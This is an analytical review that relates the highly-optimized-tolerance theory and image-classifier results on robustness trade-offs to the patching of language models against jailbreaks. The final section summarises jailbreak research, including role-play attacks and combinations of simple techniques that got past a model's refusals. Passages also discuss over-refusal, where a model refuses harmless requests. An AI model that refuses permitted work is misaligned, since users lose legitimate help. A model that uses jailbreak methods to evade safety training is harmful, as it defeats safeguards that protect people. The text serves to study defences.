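The forest model hides its main trade-off in geometry. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduce it to an allocation problem. Hazard i occurs with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the designer spends an amount r<sub>i</sub> on protection against it, and the loss f(r<sub>i</sub>) falls as r<sub>i</sub> rises. The designer has a total budget R and solves

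$$\min_{r}\;\sum_i p_i\,f(r_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i\le R$$

Suppose a designer divides a budget of 1 between two hazards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a hazard causes a loss of 1/r if the designer has spent r on it. This is one case of Doyle and Carlson's loss function, apart from a constant. The expected loss is lowest when spending a little more on either hazard would reduce it equally, since otherwise the designer could reduce it further by moving money from one hazard to the other. So p<sub>i</sub>/r<sub>i</sub>² is the same for both hazards, and spending is proportional to the square root of probability. The common hazard gets 0.75 and the rare one 0.25.

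The tuned design has an expected loss of 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an even split. If the probabilities then swap, the tuned design's expected loss rises to 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.73, while the even split's stays at 2.0.

| Design | Cost with expected probabilities | Cost if probabilities swap | Cost if only the second hazard occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, budget 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
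| Tuned split, budget 1 | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| Even split, budget 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tuned split, budget 2 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The tuned design can tolerate a moderate mistake, since it beats the even split as long as the first hazard accounts for more than three-quarters of events. It does worst if an opponent can choose the hazard, because the opponent will always choose the second.

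People have described the trade-off between robustness and fragility in highly optimized tolerance (HOT) as something close to a conservation law. *HIGHLY OPTIMIZED TOLERANCE*, a 2000 news summary from the American Institute of Physics, likened the trade-off to energy conservation and predicted that attempts to violate it would fail. Zimmer (2007), in *Discover*, reported Doyle's view that tuning a system to be robust under one set of conditions makes it fragile under others. Doyle's lecture slides (2012) also put the phrase "conservation laws" beside constraints on robustness and fragility.

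The two-hazard example does not support so strong a claim, because it fixes only the budget. The two losses add up to 4 with an even split and 5.33 with the tuned one, so tuning raises their unweighted total. Doubling the budget halves every loss and cuts the cost after a swap from 3.73 to 1.87, which is less than the cost of an even split of the original budget. After the swap, the tuned design's cost is still 1.87 times that of an even split of the doubled budget, so extra resources reduce the damage without removing the relative disadvantage of having guessed wrong.

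A patch's effect on other hazards also depends on where its protection comes from. If a designer splits a protection budget evenly between two hazards and then moves 0.25 of the budget from the second to the first, the first loss falls from 2 to 1.33 and the second rises from 2 to 4, which is negative transfer. If the designer instead adds 0.25 of new protection to the first hazard, the first loss falls by the same amount and the second stays at 2. Someone who measured only the first hazard could not tell these two patches apart.

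*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (Stromberg and Carlson, 2006) models how the immune system ages. As the body encounters infections, memory cells tuned to them replace naive cells, which have not yet encountered a pathogen. This reallocation makes the modelled immune system better at handling common infections and worse at handling rare ones, even though none of its cells wear out. Stromberg and Carlson do not rule out wear as a further cause in real bodies.

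### How well does HOT match real data?

HOT attracted attention partly because it predicts power laws. In a power law, the number of events above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size, so very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Doyle and Carlson's allocation model fit data on 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and about 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University very well.

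This is weak evidence that optimisation produced the pattern, because other mechanisms also generate power laws. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody planned either system as a whole, and that recent fires have much the same size distribution as fires from before human intervention. The forest model also fits the data less well. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of it exactly and found that fires above ten times a given size should be about a thirtieth as common as fires above that size, whereas in the data for real fires they are about a third as common.

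Biologists have also looked for uneven sensitivity inside cells. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analysed three mathematical models of the cell cycle and reported that the fragile mechanisms are targets in clinical cancer trials. HOT predicts uneven sensitivity, but finding it does not show that strengthening one mechanism weakened another.

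### What does caution cost?

Newman and colleagues had a more practical objection to HOT. A designer who maximises average yield accepts occasional disastrous fires even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks fall exactly as expected. They compare this to a gambler who maximises the average return on each bet and so eventually goes broke. A cautious designer can give large losses extra weight, by maximising the average of

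$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, this is the same as maximising yield. Lower values of α penalise large fires more heavily. At α = −3, for example, a fire that burns 90 per cent of the forest counts about 143 times as much as one that burns half. When α is negative, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad, so the best design never allows it.

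They called this approach "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the ordinary HOT design had a mean yield of 0.904. The cautious designs yielded 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Getting rid of the largest fires therefore lowered the mean yield by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

The two-hazard example shows why caution can add so little to the expected loss. Near the optimum, moving a little of the budget barely changes that loss. Splitting the budget two-thirds to one-third raises the expected loss from 1.60 to 1.65, but it reduces the loss from the second hazard from 4 to 3 and lowers the expected loss if the hazards swap probabilities from 3.73 to 2.85.

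Newman and colleagues conjectured that cautious designs would also cope better when sparks land in different places or firebreaks fail, because their largest patches are smaller. They did not test this and warned that caution could reduce performance much more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's allocation model. Carlson and Doyle had already noted that engineers commonly accept less than the peak yield to gain a margin of safety. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of the trade-off a designer has to accept.

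A cautious developer would give extra weight to the worst-performing attack family instead of the average. This only works for families the developer can measure, whereas the designer in Newman and colleagues' model knows the whole map and cares more about its worst part.

### Ariane 5 and the Internet

Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it names the system, the property that should stay the same, and the set of disturbances. The set of disturbances corresponds to a threat model. They also argue that most of the complexity in advanced technology exists to provide robustness, and that this complexity is a source of new failures.

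One of their examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. It had two flight computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. Shortly after launch a software fault crashed the main computer. The backup had crashed moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and served no purpose in that phase of the flight. A second computer protects against a broken component, but not against a mistake that both computers share. (NIST's warning that a jailbreak filter and the model behind it may have overlapping weaknesses is about the same problem.)

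Alderson and Doyle also say that near-perfect digital hardware "merely shifts fragilities" from component failures to the checking of software. "Shifts" could mean two things here. If hardware faults become rare, software faults will make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the software is no worse than before. But reliable hardware also lets engineers build much larger programs, which contain new mistakes. Only the second effect adds fragility, and we can't separate the two effects from an accident record alone.

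The Internet shows why we shouldn't assume that a general pattern reveals where a system is weak. Some physicists had proposed that a few highly connected routers hold the Internet together, so that it would survive random failures but collapse if someone attacked these hubs. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) compared this theory with the published design of Abilene, an American academic network. Abilene's core was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities and had no such hubs. Its highly connected routers were at the edges, where losing one would have only local effects.

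Doyle and colleagues then compared toy networks that had the same number of links at each router but different wiring. One modelled on Abilene could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as one built around hubs. The Internet does have serious weaknesses, including a lack of security, according to Alderson and Doyle, but the hub theory was wrong about where the main one was. Describing language models as "robust yet fragile" could mislead in the same way, because the phrase doesn't identify which inputs the models are weak on or what caused the weakness.

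### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, with many interacting parts that adjust to each other and to their surroundings, and that simple attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, new highways built to relieve congestion can attract enough drivers to bring it back. Trained networks also often contain several components that do the same job, so if a developer blocks one, another may still work.

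Critics reply that the argument is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they have trouble controlling it. They also object that most of the examples are single interventions, whereas someone who tries repeatedly can learn from each failure. This second objection is especially relevant to adversarial training, which consists of repeated attempts.

Another objection is that drivers and bacteria benefit from getting around a restriction, but the parts of a network do not. Supporters answer that larger groups of neurons might come to behave adaptively, and that a deployed model is part of a larger system that includes its users. The first answer is speculative, and the second, though clearly true, supports attack displacement rather than negative transfer. In the highway example, congestion returns because drivers respond to the extra space, not because the road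 has got worse.

### Can a system gain from attacks?

In *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Jin and Lee (2025) call for AI safety to become "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve under stress. They criticise what they call "patch-and-pray" defences and observe that new jailbreaks often appear within days of an update. They recommend continual stress testing, outside testers and benchmarks that change as attacks do.

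Their formal definition starts from a gap Δ(t), the difference between the best achievable performance in the real world and the performance of the policy that looks best under the developers' beliefs at time t. In simplified form, they average this gap over successive updates:

$$\mathcal{R}(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t)$$

A system is antifragile if this average falls as T increases and fragile if it rises. A repeatedly patched system could therefore be either, depending on whether the patches narrow the gap.

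The definition usefully frames the question as one about change over time, but it would be a poor test of whether weaknesses have moved. If the gap is 10, then 4, then 6, its running average falls from 10 to 7 to 6.67, so the system still counts as antifragile even though the last update made it worse. Because the gap is a single total, gains in some places can also mask losses in others. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, since that would require knowing the best possible policy in the real world.

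Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in sufficiently complex environments. The theorem they cite shows that, with at least three states and two time steps, mistaken beliefs can make a disastrous policy look best. It does not show that every developer makes such mistakes or that each patch creates new ones. Jin and Lee call designing antifragile methods an open problem and accept that no method can avoid every rare failure.

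### Does safety training meet HOT's conditions?

Safety training partly resembles HOT, since developers optimise against a list of attacks much as the forester optimises against expected sparks. Developers also have limited computing power and staff time, and can tolerate only so much over-refusal. Over-refusal is the closest counterpart to a firebreak, which protects the forest but takes up space where trees could grow. If developers train a model to refuse fewer harmless requests while testing only familiar attacks, they might remove protection that nobody was measuring, as selection did with the hares. HOT makes this a reasonable hypothesis but provides no evidence that it happens in language models.

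Important evidence is missing on whether defending against one family of attacks leaves less protection against others. In the two-hazard example, money spent on one hazard does nothing for the other, and Doyle and Carlson call the independence of their hazards one of their strongest assumptions. That assumption may not hold for jailbreak defences, because *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports transfer between dissimilar jailbreaks.

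Some overlap between the protections would change the result considerably. Suppose each unit spent on one hazard also counts as half a unit against the other. The best design then spends the whole budget of 1 on the common hazard, and the loss from the rare one is 2, down from 4 without overlap. If the probabilities swap, the expected loss is 1.9 for the tuned design and 1.33 for an even split. The penalty for tuning is therefore 0.57, compared with 1.73 without overlap.

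HOT designs perform well because the disturbances they neglect are rare. Thin firebreaks don't attract sparks, but attackers seek out thin protection. In the two-hazard example, attackers shifting to the less protected hazard could raise the loss from 1.6 to 4 with no change to the design.

HOT suggests testing the same patch on models with more capacity or a larger budget for safety training. If patches cause negative transfer because protection is scarce, they should cause less of it in these models. If the harm stayed the same however much capacity the developer added, the cause would have to be something other than scarcity, such as a conflict between the kinds of robustness.

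## What trade-offs between kinds of robustness have been proved for classifiers?

A patch might weaken a model elsewhere because the model has limited capacity, or because two kinds of robustness conflict, so that no model of any size could have both. Researchers have proved such conflicts for simple artificial tasks and looked for them in image classifiers, where adversarial training began. Many of the main results date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers still find the same patterns.

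Attackers usually try to fool an image classifier by changing pixel values slightly. The threat model limits the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit caps the change to any single pixel, so the attacker can alter every pixel a little. An ℓ<sub>1</sub> limit caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and lies between the other two.

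### A task where two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

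Here 𝒩(yη, 1) is a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a constant. If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 2, then η is 0.02. The strong feature x<sub>0</sub> has the right sign 95 per cent of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 50.8 per cent of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign 97.7 per cent of the time.

An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. This hardly affects x<sub>0</sub>, but it can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, making them look exactly like the other class. An ℓ<sub>1</sub> attacker with a total budget of 2 can change x<sub>0</sub> from +1 to −1. The same budget applied to the weak features would change their sum by only 2, and that sum is typically about 200. A classifier that uses only x<sub>0</sub> therefore resists the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack but fails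 against the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack, while one that sums the weak features does the reverse.

No cleverer classifier can escape this. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 input after the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack or a −1 input after the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack, and the two have identical distributions. Whatever the classifier answers, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. If A<sub>∞</sub> and A<sub>1</sub> are its accuracies under these two attacks, then

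$$A_\infty + A_1 = 1$$

for every possible classifier. This is a true conservation law. An attacker may have even better options within the same limits, so the average error is at least one half, no better than always guessing the same class.

The trade-off depends on the sizes of the attacks. If the ℓ<sub>1</sub> budget is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of x<sub>0</sub>, and the classifier that uses x<sub>0</sub> is 95 per cent accurate against both attacks.

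Tramèr and Boneh similarly prove that robustness to small shifts and rotations is nearly incompatible with robustness to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and give x<sub>0</sub> a little noise of its own. A shift or rotation can move x<sub>0</sub> to any of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. The weak features all have the same distribution, so moving them makes no difference. A classifier can therefore resist shifts by ignoring the N positions and using the other weak features, but the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack then defeats it. If it relies on x<sub>0</sub> instead, a shift can hide x<sub>0</sub> among neighbours whose noise is about as large as its signal. The hiding is imperfect, so the average error could be below one half, but only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

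These proofs assume the attacker can disguise either class as the other, whereas people who write jailbreaks disguise only harmful requests. Suppose +1 means harmful, attackers alter only harmful inputs, and a filter refuses an input if either x<sub>0</sub> or the sum of the weak features points to harm. With the numbers above, the filter catches about 95 per cent of harmful inputs after the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack and about 98 per cent after the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack, but it also refuses about 7 per cent of harmless inputs. It mostly avoids the trade-off between robustness to the two attacks by refusing more harmless inputs, although an attacker who could make both changes at once would still get through.

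### How large is the trade-off on real images?

Tramèr and Boneh then trained classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The last column counts an image only if the classifier got it right under both attacks.

| Model trained against | No attack | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack | ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack | Both attacks tried |
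|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against either attack also improved accuracy against the other. The trade-off appears only when the model trained on both attacks is compared with the two models trained on only one, which it trails by 5.3 and 3.7 points. This gap comes from defending against both attacks, and a developer who patched an undefended model would not see it as new damage.

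The results for shifts and rotations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were similar. Models trained against only one kind of change scored 91.4 per cent against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes and 94.6 per cent against shifts and rotations, while a model trained on both scored 89.6 and 85.6 per cent. That model withstood both kinds of change, applied separately, on 83.8 per cent of images, but on only 62.6 per cent when the attacker combined a smaller amount of each.

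Training against ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks together on MNIST gave the worst result. Models trained against only one of these attack types scored 91.1, 78.5 and 71.8 per cent respectively against that type, but the best jointly trained model withstood all three on only 52.4 per cent of images. Part of the problem was gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest, and training can hide this information without removing the weakness. The model trained only against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks scored 78.1 per cent against a gradient-based ℓ<sub>2</sub> attack but 14.0 per cent against one that used no gradients. A tester using only the first attack would have concluded that ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training also gave strong protection against ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks. With all the attacks combined,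 the model's ℓ<sub>2</sub> accuracy was 11.3 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for an undefended model.

### Better on noise, worse in fog

Some image models perform worse after hardening. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared CIFAR10 models on 15 common corruptions, each at five levels of severity, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on some of these corruptions. Gaussian training adds random noise to the training images, and AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of transformations.

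| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

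Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by 15 points and lowered it on fog by 17. Yin and colleagues explain this by the spatial frequency of the corruptions, meaning how rapidly they vary across the image. Noise has much of its energy in fine detail, at high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly affect broad areas of light and dark. Both Gaussian and adversarial training taught models to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which helps with noise and hurts when fog distorts those patterns. (These frequencies obey no counterpart of Bode's integral.)

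Whether adversarial training made the model more robust overall depends on the weight given to each corruption. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent, but a standard benchmark score got 8 per cent worse. That score divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error before averaging, so it gives great weight to fog, where the ordinary model made few errors and the adversarially trained model made nearly three times as many.

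AutoAugment is evidence against a necessary trade-off. It improved accuracy on clean images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations, which would have overlapped with the test. They caution that it still lost robustness at some frequencies. The frequency explanation is also incomplete, because training a model on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent.

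Robustness can also transfer in only one direction. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, set each disturbance to a strength that reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on naturally disturbed images, whereas training on elastic distortion, wave distortion or partly covered images also helped against adversarial changes. The adversarial changes were mild, since stronger ones can reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

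### Models that ignore changes they should notice

A classifier is normally called robust if it gives the same answer after a small change to its input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "excessive invariance" for keeping the same answer when the change alters the correct one. The researchers turned an image of a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models with excessive invariance still labeled it a 3.

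Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within the limits that defenders commonly use, asked 40 people to label the results, and tested models on the altered digits that people now saw as a different digit. On clean images, the undefended model and all five hardened models matched people's labels 99 per cent of the time. When a small number of pixels were changed, the undefended model matched people's labels 80 per cent of the time and the hardened models 27 to 58 per cent. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the undefended model matched them 51 per cent of the time and the hardened models 8 to 27 per cent.

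Even a model with a mathematical guarantee of robustness often disagreed with people about altered digits. The model was proved to keep its original label for at least 87 per cent of test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but the proof did not cover whether people would still agree with that label. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time.

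The conflict arises because pixel distance differs from perceived distance. Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns a particular 3 into a 5, while thickening its strokes changes 60 pixels and leaves it a 3. The thicker strokes may fool a model trained to ignore changes of up to 19 pixels, but a model trained to ignore changes of up to 60 must also ignore the change that makes a 5. A distance that matched human judgement would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem, although models trained this way against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

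Over-refusal is the likely counterpart in language models, for example when a model still refuses a harmful request after a few changed words have made it harmless.

### Training on several attacks at once

A poor training method can make a conflict between two goals look worse than it is. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The usual methods run a separate attack of each type on every image, then train either on the most damaging result or on all of them. Their method instead uses a single attack that tries an ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, an ℓ<sub>2</sub> and an ℓ<sub>1</sub> step at each stage and takes the most damaging. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR10.

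| Training | No attack | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | ℓ<sub>2</sub> | ℓ<sub>1</sub> | All three tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Most damaging of three attacks | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Single combined attack | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

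Training with the combined attack gave 47.0 per cent accuracy against all three kinds of attack, compared with 34.9 and 40.6 per cent for the earlier methods, using the same images, attack limits and type of network. Neither the task nor the size of the model can explain this difference, so the earlier methods must have caused part of the apparent trade-off. Against ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks, the new model was more accurate than a model trained only on those attacks. Against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks, it came within 3 percentage points of the model trained only on those.

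On MNIST, training with the combined attack raised accuracy against all three types of attack from 42.1 to 58.4 per cent. But the model scored only 62.7 per cent against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks, compared with 90.3 per cent for the specialist, so better training narrowed the gap without closing it. The method also requires the developer to know every type of attack in advance and search each one well. The accuracies are upper limits, as in any test that uses known attacks.

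Combining several networks can help further. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model that sends each image to suitable specialist components. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy against all three types was still low, at 18.2 per cent, but the better of two earlier methods reached 15.9. It was also more accurate on clean images and against each type separately. A model's accuracy against the type it was trained on remains a poor guide to its accuracy against the others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from a public robustness leaderboard and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower against the worst type than against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> alone.

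### Does a larger model have less fragility?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a link between robustness and model size. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in input that caused it. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can never change its output by more than the distance its input moves. For a model f with p parameters that closely fits n training examples, each with d dimensions, the theorem gives approximately

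$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a model with 60,000 parameters must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. This minimum halves with each fourfold increase in parameters, falling to 1 at about 47 million.

The proof starts from the fact that, in many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an e<sup>−nd/L²</sup> chance of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e<sup>p</sup> meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match the labels. This rearranges to the formula above.

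The theorem assumes that the inputs have this concentration property, called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. It also assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's training error is below the noise level, and that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, which are of moderate size. The conclusion need not hold if a developer stops training before the error falls below the noise level.

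Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker lower bound of about √(n/p) for any bounded data. It also shows that if the number of examples grows fast enough compared with the dimension, no model of any size can fit all the examples smoothly in the worst case. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension to the loss functions commonly used for classification.

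Bubeck and Sellke's result counts against a general conservation law because the minimum fragility depends on the model's size. Their construction with n(d + 1) parameters fits the data with a small Lipschitz constant, so the fragility that a larger model can avoid does not have to reappear under some other small change. But the theorem only sets a minimum and does not ensure that training finds the smooth solution. A small Lipschitz constant also offers little protection against large changes. Shifting an image by 3 pixels can be a large change in pixel distance, and rewriting a prompt can also be a large change.

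Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to 3 million. The theorem suggests that one to ten million parameters are needed if the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. They call this comparison highly speculative.

### Defences added one after another

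Developers rarely know every attack in advance, so they patch a model as new ones appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) simulated this on CIFAR10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first trained a model against ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks, then fine-tuned it in turn on attacks that bend the image, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks, and attacks that shift the image's colours. The table gives accuracies in per cent. In its first four rows, each stage used only the newest attack.

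| Latest training | ℓ<sub>2</sub> | Bending | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Colour | All four tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Bending | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Colour | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| All stages, with replay and regularisation | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

Training against bending cut accuracy against ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks by 24 points. It also cut accuracy against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks, which the model had not yet trained on, from 28.4 to 6.1 per cent, so patching one attack clearly made the model more vulnerable to an unpatched one. The next stage restored the ℓ<sub>2</sub> accuracy without using any ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks, but removed most of the protection against bending. After four rounds of patching, the model withstood all four attacks on 2.5 per cent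 of images, barely more than at the start.

The last row shows that most of this erosion was avoidable. In replay, the developer keeps training on old attacks along with the new one, and here replay used the attacks the model was failing on most often. Regularisation penalises the model when an attack moves its internal scores far from their values on the clean image. Replay alone raised the final figure from 2.5 to 29.4 per cent, and adding regularisation raised it to 34.9. Training a new model on all four attacks from the start reached 37.4 per cent but took 61 hours instead of 27. Dai and colleagues report that their method does not beat existing ones in every setting, and that training from scratch did better on their two other image sets.

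Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, tested more pairs of attacks. They started with a model that already resisted ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks and fine-tuned it briefly on each of several attacks from a set of 21. Training on pixel-level attacks improved accuracy against most attacks that imitate effects such as fog and blur, but training on those attacks usually reduced accuracy against pixel-level ones. The changes in accuracy added up to slightly less than zero, but this does not support conservation, because the sum combines many separate rounds of training.

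Wang and colleagues blame parameter drift, in which training on one attack moves the parameters out of the region that protects against others. They derive a safe distance for two attacks:

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \;<\; \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and R<sub>avg</sub> is the average loss under the two attacks. The gradient ∇R<sub>avg</sub> measures how steeply that loss changes with the parameters, and λ<sub>max</sub> measures how sharply it curves. ψ is the angle between the direction that reduces the average loss fastest and the direction that reduces the new attack's loss fastest. If ψ is below 90 degrees, a small enough step in the second direction will not raise the average loss. The formula is a local approximation and covers only the average loss.

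They propose switching attacks at every training step, choosing each by its estimated effect on all the others. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that protection against past attacks gradually weakens, and proposes sending inputs through different specialist components to preserve it.

### Task, capacity or training method?

A larger model or better training can overcome a trade-off unless the conflict is in the task itself. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem describes such a conflict, in which two attacks can make inputs from opposite classes indistinguishable. Excessive invariance is another when the developer defines robustness by a distance that doesn't match differences in meaning. A developer can avoid these conflicts only by changing the problem, for example by assuming a weaker attacker, choosing a better measure of similarity or accepting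 errors on harmless inputs.

The evidence that limited capacity causes this trade-off is weaker. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, under their assumptions, small models must be fragile, but they don't show that hardening a small model against one attack must make it worse against another. One way to run the capacity test that HOT suggests would be to repeat an experiment like Dai and colleagues' with models of several sizes.

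The training method explains much of the damage in the experiments. Maini and colleagues improved joint robustness without changing the task or enlarging the network, and Dai and colleagues prevented most of the loss of robustness from successive patches. AutoAugment avoided the losses on fog and contrast, so resisting noise doesn't require them. The gap of nearly 28 points between the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> specialist and the joint model on MNIST remains unexplained. It could be due to a real conflict in the task, too small a network, or a training method that can still be improved.

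## Does training against one attack protect a language model from others?

Training an image classifier against one attack usually gave it some protection against others, but occasionally made it more vulnerable to them. Attacks on language models vary much more than changes to pixels do. An attacker can add nonsense to a request, reword it completely or build up to it over a long conversation. How much a patch for one attack protects against others therefore depends partly on why safety training misses so many inputs.

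### Why does safety training miss inputs?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two causes of jailbreaks that NIST's taxonomy lists. The first is competing objectives, where the goal of following instructions conflicts with the goal of refusing harmful requests. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. The paper attributes this mismatch to the training data, because the text that teaches a model its abilities is far more varied than the text that teaches it to refuse.

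If mismatched generalisation is the main problem, a patch should protect against its own examples and inputs the model treats as similar, and leave the model's behaviour on other inputs unchanged. If competing objectives are the main problem, an attacker who loses one way of setting the objectives against each other can look for another. Neither cause implies that a patch makes the model more vulnerable to other inputs.

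Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including a few controls, on 32 harmful requests. Anthropic appears to have trained one of the target models, Claude v1.3, to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on 75 per cent of requests, but it never worked on Claude, which refused even a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet a combination of simple techniques succeeded on 84 per cent of requests to Claude, and an attacker who could try 28 of the methods on each request always found one that worked.

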